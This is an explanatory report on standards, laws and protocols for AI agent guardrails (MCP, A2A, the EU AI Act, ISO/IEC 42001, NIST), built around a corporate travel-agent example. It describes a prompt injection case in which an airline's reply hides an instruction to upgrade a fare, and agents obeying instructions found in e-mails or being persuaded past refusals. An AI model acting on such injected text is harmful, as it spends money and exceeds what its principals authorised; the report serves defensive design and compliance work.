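# Standards and protocols for AI guardrails and communication between AI systems, and how mature they are

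## What is being standardised, and how to tell a standard from a proposal

An AI guardrail is a rule that limits what an AI system may take in, say or do while it runs, together with the mechanism that enforces the rule. A communication protocol for AI is an agreed set of message formats and rules that separately built AI systems use to communicate with software tools and one another. Governments, standards bodies, foundations, companies and researchers have all published documents on these subjects, but the documents vary widely in authority and adoption. Some are enforced with fines, others carry no penalty but are built into many products, and a fair number are drafts that a couple of engineers posted online and then let lapse.

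An employee tells her company's AI travel agent that she has to be in Lisbon for a meeting next week. The agent checks her calendar for free days, requests a fare from a second agent run by the airline, gets an offer and pays with the company card. In *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, Rosenberg and Jennings (2025) used a very similar case to work out which protocols such a system needs. They distinguished traffic between a person and an agent, between an agent and a software interface, and between two agents. People already reach agents by chat, text message and telephone, and Rosenberg and Jennings saw no obvious need for new standards there, but there are gaps in the other two kinds of traffic.

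### Limits, messages and proof

The core of the travel agent is a model, a trained program that takes in text and produces text. The model alone cannot open a calendar. An agent is a model with software around it that lets it take several steps and use tools towards a goal. A tool is any outside function the agent can call, such as the calendar lookup or the card payment.

The company will want limits on what this agent does, such as a ban on fares above €800. Writing the ban into the agent's instructions is weak enforcement, because the model may misread it or lose track of it. Ordinary code that blocks any payment over €800 is much stronger. Rosenberg and Jennings want ordinary code around every action that changes something in the world. A program outside the model would show the user the booking details in readable form, collect the confirmation, send the booking request, and only then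 return the result to the model.

The company also needs messages that the airline's software can parse, or it will have to write a separate connector for each airline. A protocol supplies the shared format. Its specification is the document that sets out what an implementation must do, and a conformance test checks whether a given implementation does it. This report refers to two protocols throughout. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data, and is the most likely meaning of the phrase "Model Communication Protocol". The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent find another and hand it a task. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A moved in August into the same foundation that hosts MCP.

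The company also wants proof that the fare offer arrived unchanged and that the model it runs today is the one it tested last month. Rosenberg and Jennings point out that when the travel agent reports that the employee has confirmed the booking, the airline's agent needs a way to tell a real confirmation from one that the travel agent's model made up. They conclude that the protocol has to provide cryptographic assurance. This is usually done with a digital signature, a value computed with a private key that lets others check who signed a file or message and that it has not changed since. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), A2A version 1.0 added signatures to the Agent Card, the file in which an agent states its skills and address. A valid signature on the airline's card shows whose card it is, but not whether the airline's agent behaves well.

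Work on limits for agents lags behind work on the messages they exchange. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the agent ecosystem as generally lacking transparency and standardised safety practices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 deployed agents and found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. Platforms on which customers build their own agents generally offered guardrails as optional modules. A company could therefore build the travel agent with well-specified message formats but still have to devise most of the agent's limits itself.

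### Why an agent's message differs from an ordinary software call

An agent's message looks like any other request between computers. A sample request in the release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026) names a method (a tool call), a tool (search) and one argument (a query, "otters"). In conventional software, these fields would largely determine what happens next, because a programmer has decided in advance what the receiving program does with each one, and the program rejects whatever does not fit.

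With agents, some of the fields hold natural language, which a model at the other end interprets. Rosenberg and Jennings expect the travel agent's model to read descriptions supplied by other agents to decide which one can help, before any task begins. They note that descriptions in Spanish would better suit an agent operating in Spanish. The task can also be written in prose. In one of their cases, a travel agent asks a travel blog's agent for popular spring beach destinations for people living in New York, and requests the answer in a structured format. The arrangement is attractive because the agents can exchange a question like this without a programmer having anticipated it.

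A message can follow every rule of a protocol and still carry a prompt injection, which is text from an outside source that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. Suppose an airline's reply to a travel agent's model contains the correct fare and, in a free-text field for remarks, a line telling the model to upgrade the return leg to business class. Every field has the right type, but the model reads the remark along with the fare and may act on it. Rosenberg and Jennings warn that a malicious agent could use prompt injection to reach the interfaces that another agent has permission to call, and they call such attacks "notoriously difficult to prevent".

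When a vendor states that its agent conforms to a protocol, readers can conclude only that the agent sends and accepts messages of the right form. The poisoned fare offer would pass a conformance test of the message format. Stopping it requires guardrails and limits on the agent's permissions.

### Who approves a document, and whom it binds

The word "standard" is used loosely in this field, so it helps to check which body approved the text. Formal standards come from organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the European committees CEN and CENELEC, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).

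| Kind of document | Who approves it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | Everyone within its scope, under threat of penalties | The EU AI Act |
| Formal standard | The members of ISO, CEN-CENELEC or ETSI | Nobody, until a law or contract makes it compulsory | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation |
| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the European Commission's request; the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal | Nobody directly, but those who follow it gain a presumption of compliance with the law it covers | A cited standard under the EU AI Act |
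| Government framework | A ministry or agency | Usually nobody; sometimes public bodies and their suppliers | The AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST |
| Foundation-hosted specification | The project's maintainers | Only those who choose to implement it | MCP, A2A |
| Internet-Draft | Nobody; its authors post it | Nobody | Rosenberg and Jennings' framework |
| Company framework | The company's management | The company itself, and others through contracts | An AI developer's published safety policy |
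| Research proposal | Nobody, or a journal's reviewers | Nobody | A paper that proposes new message types |

Most standards are still not legally binding. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, notes that a small number of regimes are starting to make some risk management practices legal requirements. A contract can also make a voluntary specification binding on the parties that sign it. For example, the airline is bound to use a particular version of MCP if its agreement with the travel company requires it.

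Foundation-hosted specifications are the hardest to classify. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) distinguishes between the open standards of bodies like ISO and vendor-controlled specifications that people treat as standards because so many products use them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has features of both. Its text is openly licensed, and anyone may contribute. Under the project's governance rules, Core Maintainers vote on proposals, and seats belong to individuals, not companies. But two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. According to Techzine, the foundation above them has a Governing Board for strategy, budget and membership policy and a separate Technical Committee. National standards bodies have no vote in this arrangement.

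Internet-Drafts cause the most confusion because they look official. They appear on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises many of the internet's basic protocols, in the same layout as its finished documents. Salz and Bradner write that Internet-Drafts have "no official standards status whatsoever", and that a draft is marked as expired if nobody updates it for six months. Rosenberg and Jennings' framework is an Internet-Draft with an expiry date of 22 April 2026. Its intended status was only informational, so even publication would not have made it a standard. It remains a good analysis of the problem, but a vendor who claims to "comply" with it is not claiming to meet any standard.

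Many of the IETF's finished documents, known as RFCs (Requests for Comments), are purely informational or experimental. Only those on the IETF's standards track can become Internet Standards, and its steering group must approve each step.

Research proposals are the furthest from practical use, though they can show what the existing texts lack. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, wrote out messages that a group of agents could use to admit a member, challenge a claim or cast a blind vote. They compared five existing protocols and found that none included voting. Developers could already send such messages through A2A as plain content, but two companies that did so would have no shared rule for what a vote means.

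### Five questions about maturity

IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?* notes that many agent protocols are at an early stage and that there are no standard benchmarks for comparing them, so each business has to assess them itself. The assessment here uses five questions.

1. Is there a fixed text, with a process for changing it?
2. Do independent implementations work together?
3. Is there a public conformance test?
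4. Do organisations run it in production?
5. Must anyone comply, and who checks?

The IETF has a comparable rule that is stricter in places. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011), better known as RFC 6410, sets two maturity levels, Proposed Standard and Internet Standard. To become an Internet Standard, a specification must meet four criteria. It must have at least two independent implementations that work together, with widespread deployment and successful operational experience. It must have no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with deployed ones, and no unused features that greatly increase complexity. If the technology is patented, at least two implementers must have separately obtained licences.

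The first criterion covers questions 2 and 4, and the IETF's publication process covers question 1. Question 3 has no counterpart because Housley and colleagues deliberately dropped an older requirement for a formal interoperability report, on the ground that deployment and use are enough to show that implementations work together. That is reasonable for traffic that either gets through or fails, but it suits agents less well. The travel agent and the airline's agent could exchange well-formed messages for months while a permission check on one side did nothing, and heavy use would not reveal it, which is why tests need a separate question. On question 5, the IETF compels no one; Salz and Bradner describe the internet as resting on "voluntary adherence" to open protocols.

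RFC 6410 also warns against reading too much into formal rank. It reports that the vast majority of standards-track documents enter as Proposed Standards and never advance. OAuth 2.0, the authorisation framework behind many "log in with" buttons, spent more than a decade as a Proposed Standard while much of the web depended on it. A specification can have low formal status and still be very widely used, so the five questions treat status and use separately. Salz and Bradner's text would replace RFC 6410 but keep all four of its criteria. In July 2026, *2026bis update* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) still listed another round of comments and a further review as next steps, so the 2011 rule remained in force.

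The MCP version dated 2026-07-28 scores unevenly. It clearly passes question 1, though only recently. Its text is fixed, and changes go through written proposals. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) reports a new guarantee that features will remain for at least twelve months after they are deprecated, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets a schedule of two releases a year. But the same version removed the opening handshake on which every earlier version relied, and McCaffrey, a Core Maintainer, calls this version the largest revision since launch.

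The evidence on question 2 is good but partly second-hand. The project's own code libraries in four programming languages supported the new version on the day of release, but four libraries from one project are weaker evidence than the separate code bases described in RFC 6410. Outside the project, pgEdge documents a server that handles the July version and four older ones side by side. A supplier's statement of support is still weaker evidence than a demonstration that two independently written programs work together.

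MCP has a public test suite. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification*, an article on a third-party site, describes a rule that standards-track proposals now need matching test scenarios before they can become final. MCP is clearly in production use, but how much is hard to measure. In its announcement, the project reports close to half a billion downloads a month across its main libraries, though that figure can include automated systems fetching the same copy repeatedly. A better sign of use, from the same announcement, is that agents now make nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries at Honeycomb, a software-monitoring company.

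MCP fails question 5 outright. Its specification contains many requirements, such as that clients check which server issued a login response before using it. But no law requires the travel company or the airline to adopt MCP, and no regulator checks whether their software follows the specification. If the airline skips the login check, it takes a security risk and may breach a contract, but the travel company may never find out unless someone tests the airline's system.

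## Finding which laws and management standards apply to guardrails

No law requires a company to use MCP or A2A, but laws do apply to what an agent does, such as booking flights or spending money. A company that runs an agent should look first at the law, because it is mandatory, then at standards an outside auditor can certify it against, and then at frameworks where it only declares its own compliance. None of the main texts sets a general pass mark for guardrails, so the company will have to decide for itself how often a filter may fail.

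### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) regulates AI roughly as EU law regulates lifts and toys. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the Act is modelled on product safety rules rather than on earlier digital laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Someone has to assess riskier AI systems against a list of requirements before they go into use, and technical standards set out those requirements in more detail.

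Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally and has fewer duties. A company that builds an AI travel agent for its own staff on a model bought from another company is a provider, even though it never sells the agent. If it rents a finished agent from a software vendor, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer.

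The Act's requirements depend on what the system is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, describes four levels of risk, from nine banned practices down to uses with little or no risk. The high-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating people's credit. Booking flights is not among them, but an AI travel agent could become high-risk if the company also has it rank employees by how often they break the travel policy and sends the ranking to their managers for appraisals. Evaluating workers is one of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission has also released draft guidelines on classification. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that they deal with complex and interconnected systems, which makes them relevant to a company whose travel agent sends data to its personnel software.

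The Act comes closest to a general description of guardrails in its duties for high-risk systems. The Commission's Joint Research Centre lists these duties as risk management, data quality and governance, logging, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Articles 9, 14 and 15 matter most for guardrails.

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then remove the risks it can through design, add controls for those that remain, and give deployers the information they need. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. The Act lets the provider choose the thresholds.

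Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a system be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting its output out of habit, override a result, and stop the system. For the travel agent, the company could do this with a screen that shows the booking and waits for the employee's confirmation. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires, with limited exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for bookings or payments, so the company would have to decide whether a €90 train ticket needs the same screen as an €800 flight.

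Article 15 requires resilience against attacks and an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The attacks it lists are poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not mention prompt injection by name, but an airline's reply with an instruction hidden in the remarks field is fairly clearly an input designed to make the model err.

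Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that switches off a confirmation screen because it slows people down would probably breach the duty to follow the provider's instructions.

### Which dates apply after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals, the explanatory part of the text, attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, updated on 21 October, gives the same dates.

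| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the duty to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure that people are dealing with an AI; most of the remaining rules; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
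| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The high-risk rules will apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An agent may lose this exemption if its operator replaces the underlying model every few months.

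In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. This criticism is largely fair for guardrails. The Omnibus did not change the text of Articles 9, 14 and 15, so a provider that started preparing in 2025 is working towards the same requirements with a later deadline. It copied a rule from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act into the AI Act, so that a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The Omnibus also added agentic AI to the list of technology codes that assessment bodies use when applying for official designation, but it created no separate duties for agents.

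It did add a rule under which compliance can depend directly on guardrails. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it intended the system for that purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals list measures that could count, including refusal training, runtime prompt guardrails, content filters and usage restrictions. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it.

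A provider with excellent procedures but an unreliable filter could fail that test. The ban covers a narrow class of content and will rarely affect the operator of a booking agent, but it ties a system's legality more closely to how well its filters work than Articles 9, 14 and 15 do.

### What the makers of large models must do

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language model inside the travel agent. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The model's provider must document it and give those companies the information they need to understand what it can and cannot do.

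Some models also carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning their capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations carries this risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

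The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, providers write a framework that sets out which risks they will accept, test their models against it, and report the results to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The chapter suggests measures such as filtering inputs and outputs and training a model to refuse certain requests. It also mentions specialised communication protocols as a way to make groups of agents safer, but doesn't name any.

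The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8 of the Code, which requires providers to allocate four responsibilities within the company: oversight of risk, ownership of risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A provider could comply fully with Commitment 8 and still release a model that users can easily persuade to answer requests it should refuse, so the adversarial tests elsewhere in the Code are needed to detect that weakness.

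The Code has less legal force than its prominence suggests. The recitals of the Omnibus confirm that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, although the European Parliament says the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. The Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. A signatory can cite the Code when explaining how it complies, but the AI Office can still disagree.

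Companies do seem to take the Code seriously. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI had set out how its safety work matches the Code, though this is the company's own account. There are also early signs of supervision. Uuk (2026) reported in November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

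### Which European standards count

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's broad requirements into specifications engineers can build to. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, and the two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting them. It missed its first deadline of April 2025 and a second that August.

A claim of compliance with a European standard means something different at each stage of the standard's development. A draft has the prefix "prEN", and national standards bodies comment and vote on it during the enquiry stage. The finished text becomes an "EN", but it gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it. The table draws on the catalogue of Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, and on the standards bodies' entries.

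| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management (Article 17) | Published in July; cited, with effect from 14 October |
| EN 18274:2026 | Competence of AI ethicists | Published, not cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Draft; enquiry from May |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Draft; enquiry from May |
| prEN 18229-1, -2 and -3 | Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | Drafts in development |

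EN 18286 is so far the only one cited in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that the citation took effect on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), published in July by the British standards body BSI, already described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity", but this became true only with the Commission's citation. Readers can check such a claim by looking for the standard's number in the Official Journal. A supplier that still refers to "prEN 18286" is using the name of a draft that the published standard has replaced.

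Even the cited standard covers only part of the Act. The European Commission noted in its request to the standards bodies that the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements a standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for setting up and maintaining a quality management system, one part of a broader suite. A provider that follows it is presumed to satisfy Article 17, which requires such a system, but must still show by other means that a person can stop the agent and that the agent resists attack.

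The draft on risk management will help with guardrails, though perhaps less than its title suggests. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* summarises the process as identifying hazards, estimating and evaluating the risks, controlling them, and monitoring whether the controls work. According to the German standards body DIN, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The travel agent's provider would have to write down how many unauthorised bookings per thousand it considers tolerable, and an assessor could check that it had done so, but neither could use the standard to determine whether the number was too high.

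The cybersecurity draft is more concrete. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks, with objective criteria for judging them.

The committees have also been hurrying. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that an AI draft can skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well, and that JTC 21 will then address enquiry comments in the next version. A first edition may therefore come out with known objections still unanswered. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how standards bodies write these standards.

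### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Many companies have not waited for the European standards. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and organisations anywhere in the world can seek certification against it. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records through which an organisation directs its work on AI.

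ISO does not certify companies itself, so a company seeking certification hires a certification body. The auditors normally read the company's documents first, then visit to see whether people follow them. They check that management has approved an AI policy, that someone has assessed the risks and the effects on people outside the company, that staff are competent, and that the company audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, covering areas such as data, suppliers, testing and event logs. The company states which controls it applies and justifies any it leaves out. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

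An auditor examining the travel agent might ask for the risk assessment that mentions unauthorised purchases, the decision to cap payments at €800, the record of the last test and the name of the person who reads the alerts. These are worth checking, but she samples records and does not normally attack the agent herself, and the standard sets no minimum detection rate for prompt injection. An injection filter that caught 60% of attacks could pass if the company had tested it and recorded its reasons for accepting that rate. The company also chooses the scope of its management system, so the certificate might not cover the travel agent at all, and a buyer should read the scope statement first.

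ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, addresses a different weakness, which is that a certificate's reliability depends on the body that issues it. It adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for certification bodies, covering what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. A buyer can check whether a national accreditation body has accredited the certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 under these rules. Accreditation makes it less likely that the auditor lacked the necessary expertise, but the audit still does not test the filter.

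An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited that standard. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's own objectives and risks as well as the effects on others, while DIN notes that the draft European risk standard is not intended for managing risks faced by organisations.

### The argument over process standards

EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are process standards, so they govern how an organisation works and don't set performance requirements for its product. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) argues that standards can reduce legal uncertainty and, if well designed, cut costs, because companies need fewer custom solutions. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the consumer body ANEC values EN 18286 for turning legal requirements into processes that others can verify. Process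 rules also stay useful as models change. A rule that someone must retest the filter after every model change still applies to the next model, whereas a list of forbidden phrases may be useless within a month.

Critics object that such standards certify paperwork. A company can hold the required meetings and file the required forms while its agent obeys any instruction it finds in an e-mail. The draft on risk management shows how this could happen, since a provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and then assesses itself against them.

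Defenders can reply that outsiders learn what a company did from its paperwork. If a company can't produce a test log, it probably didn't run the test, and an auditor who notices the missing log has found a real fault. The process in prEN 18228 also includes monitoring whether controls work, which a provider can't do honestly without measuring them.

This is a good reason to have process standards, but a weak reason to rely on their certificates. An audit can more easily detect that a company never tested its filter than that it tested the filter badly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found few published safety results, which suggests that customers seldom see the measurements they would need to judge the testing. A buyer should therefore ask for both the certificate and the test results behind it, and give more weight to the results.

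ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on the security of AI models and systems, deals somewhat more directly with the product. It sets out 13 principles, from design to the disposal of old models, and assigns duties to developers, system operators and those who look after the data. Under one requirement, an AI system that interacts with other systems should have only the permissions it needs, and someone should assess the risk of granting them. An auditor can check the travel agent's actual access rights against this requirement. The agent fails the check if it can cancel other employees' trips when it only needs to book one. The people who build a filter still decide how strong it should be. Despite the "EN" in its name, the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited it.

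### What American frameworks offer

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and a company has to check each state's laws. The best-known federal text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificates for it.

The framework divides the work into four functions: "govern" (policies and responsibilities), "map" (describing what the system is for and whom it could affect), "measure" (testing and tracking the risks) and "manage" (acting on those risks). One outcome under "manage" is that an organisation has a working way to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. This outcome resembles the stop function in Article 14, but companies are not fined for failing to achieve it.

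NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. It describes 12 risks, including invented facts and weak information security, and suggests more than 200 actions, including adversarial testing for prompt injection. It is more explicit about this testing than the AI Act. NIST wrote the profile mainly for systems that generate content, and it has little on agents that spend money or pass tasks to one another. NIST's later AI Agent Standards Initiative may fill that gap. The profile is most useful as a list of things for a company to consider before writing its own rules.

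The White House Accord on Super Intelligence differs in that it commits named companies to particular steps. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The companies signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are to follow.

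These steps overlap with Commitment 8 of the European Code, which also separates the people who own a risk from those who provide assurance about it. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, so the Accord commits Meta to steps that the Code does not. But the commitments are voluntary, and until the minimum standards exist, it is hard to know what an auditor would hold a company to. Customers would learn far more from an outside auditor who can test a model than from one who only reads the safety team's minutes.

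### What the travel agent's operator has to do

If a company in the EU builds the travel agent for its own staff on a large supplier's model, and the agent only books trips, the company is the provider of a system that is not high-risk.

| Regime | Is the operator bound? | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties in force | Yes | Makes sure people know they are dealing with an AI; supports staff's AI literacy; checks whether the agent's text needs marking as AI-generated |
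| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Only if the agent takes on a listed use, and then from 2 December 2027 | Keeps appraisal of staff out of the agent, or prepares for Articles 9 to 15 and 17 |
| Rules and Code for general-purpose models | No, they concern the supplier | Obtains the supplier's documentation and checks whether it signed the Code |
| EN 18286 | No | Can use it for Article 17 if the agent becomes high-risk |
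| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only by contract | Puts the travel agent inside the certificate's scope and keeps test records |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Only by contract | Removes permissions the agent does not need; logs and tests its actions |
| NIST framework and profile | Only by contract | Uses them as a checklist, including for prompt injection tests |
| White House Accord | No | Asks a supplier that signed it what the outside auditor examined |

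The duties in the first row are fairly light. The Omnibus did not defer the rule on disclosing AI interactions (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). An employee who opens a program called "AI travel agent" already knows she is dealing with AI, but a hotel receptionist who gets a phone call from it may not, so the company should have the agent identify itself at the start of the call. The Omnibus softened the AI literacy duty, so the company must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any of them reaches a particular level.

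The marking rule is harder to apply. Its wording covers systems that generate synthetic text, which would include an agent that drafts e-mails to hotels. It is less clear whether the rule covers a short confirmation assembled from booking data, and the company should take legal advice before deciding that it does not apply.

The agent also handles names, calendars and perhaps passport numbers, and the AI Act leaves data protection law in force. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures that suit the risk and, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether they work. For an ordinary booking agent, this is a more direct legal reason to test a guardrail in 2026 than anything in the AI Act. Article 32 applies to guardrails that protect personal data, such as a filter that stops the agent from sending a passport number to the wrong hotel. The company needs to test the €800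 limit to protect its own money, but Article 32 does not obviously require that test.

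## Writing a guardrail and measuring whether it works

After working out its legal duties, a company still has to write the rules that limit its travel agent and decide how many mistakes it can accept. Ordinary code can enforce some rules, such as the €800 limit on fares. Others, such as a ban on obeying instructions hidden in a supplier's message, require a model to interpret text, and the model will sometimes make mistakes. An agent that spends money usually needs both kinds of rule.

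### One booking, from request to log entry

In June 2026 Microsoft released the Agent Control Specification, an open description of when an agent's software should stop and check what is happening. It has eight checkpoints: when the agent starts and shuts down, when a request comes in, before and after each call to the model, before and after each use of a tool, and before the final answer goes out. For example, the check on incoming requests would run when the employee types "Get me to Lisbon on Tuesday and back on Thursday".

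**Input check.** Before the model reads the request, code can confirm that the employee has signed in and has not exceeded a daily request limit. It can also search for text in a fixed format, such as a card number. Code is poor at detecting attempts to talk the agent out of its instructions, because people can word them in too many ways to list. That check usually uses a guard model, which classifies text as acceptable or not.

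**Model.** The request then goes to the main model along with the company's instructions. These may mention the €800 limit, but they don't enforce it. Microsoft points out that the instructions sit in the same stream of text as user messages, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's words. Code can still control what enters that stream, for example by withholding the employee's passport number until a booking needs it and offering only the tools the task requires.

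**Check on the proposed tool call.** The model proposes to pay an airline €640. This is the best place for fixed rules, because no money has moved yet and the proposal has named fields. Code can compare the amount with the limit, look up the payee on a list of approved suppliers, and verify that the employee has confirmed the booking. It cannot easily detect that a flight landing on Tuesday evening is too late for a meeting on Tuesday morning, unless someone has put the meeting time in a field. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* documents a feature of its Azure SRE Agent that lets developers check a tool call just before it runs, using either a script for a fixed rule or a written prompt that a language model evaluates.

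**Check on the result.** The airline's reply is new text from outside the company, so it needs checking as much as the employee's request did. Code can verify that the price matches the offer and delete any field the agent doesn't need. Deleting the free-text remarks, for example, keeps an instruction hidden there to upgrade the return leg from reaching the model. If the agent needs the remarks, perhaps because they contain the baggage rules, a guard model has to check them first.

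In an output check, code can mask a passport number in the agent's answer and confirm that the booking reference matches the one the airline sent. Detecting a misleading answer, such as one that describes a non-refundable ticket as flexible, requires a model.

Code alone should write the log entry. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Agent Control Specification*, the software records the decision, a reason code, the policy that produced the decision and the time taken. By default it leaves out prompts, tool arguments and the model's output. This protects the employee's data, but an investigator could see that the payment rule had refused a call but not the amount. A company that wants to investigate incidents properly would need to keep those details in a separate record that few people can open.

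Some evidence suggests that agents follow policy much more often when something outside the model checks their actions. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports research on several leading models in which agents complied with policy 48% of the time on their own and 93% of the time with an external monitor. The size of the gain must depend heavily on which policies the researchers picked, because a monitor can enforce only what someone has managed to write as a rule.

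### Writing the fixed rules

Developers can bury the €800 limit in the agent's code, but then the security team has trouble finding it and has to rewrite it for the next agent. A policy language keeps such rules in separate files. Two are common. Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, can express almost any condition on structured data. Cedar, which Amazon created, is narrower and easier to analyse: each rule permits or forbids someone to perform an action on something, under stated conditions. In Cedar the travel agent's limit could look like this, with the amount in cents:

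```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"travel",
  action == Action::"payFare",
  resource
)
when {
  context.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.amountCents <= 80000 &&
  context.userConfirmed
};
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, so it rejects a payment in dollars or one with no amount. The author could instead have permitted all payments and added a second rule forbidding those above €800. That version would be less strict, because Cedar skips any rule it cannot evaluate. If a request had no amount, Cedar would skip the prohibition, and the general permission would let the payment through.

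Some limits depend on what the agent has already read. Microsoft gives the example of a credential for the chat service Slack, which is fine for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has opened a confidential document. A fixed rule can handle this by comparing a label that the surrounding software attaches to the document, such as "confidential", with the clearance that the company has assigned to each tool. A person or classifier must still label the document correctly.

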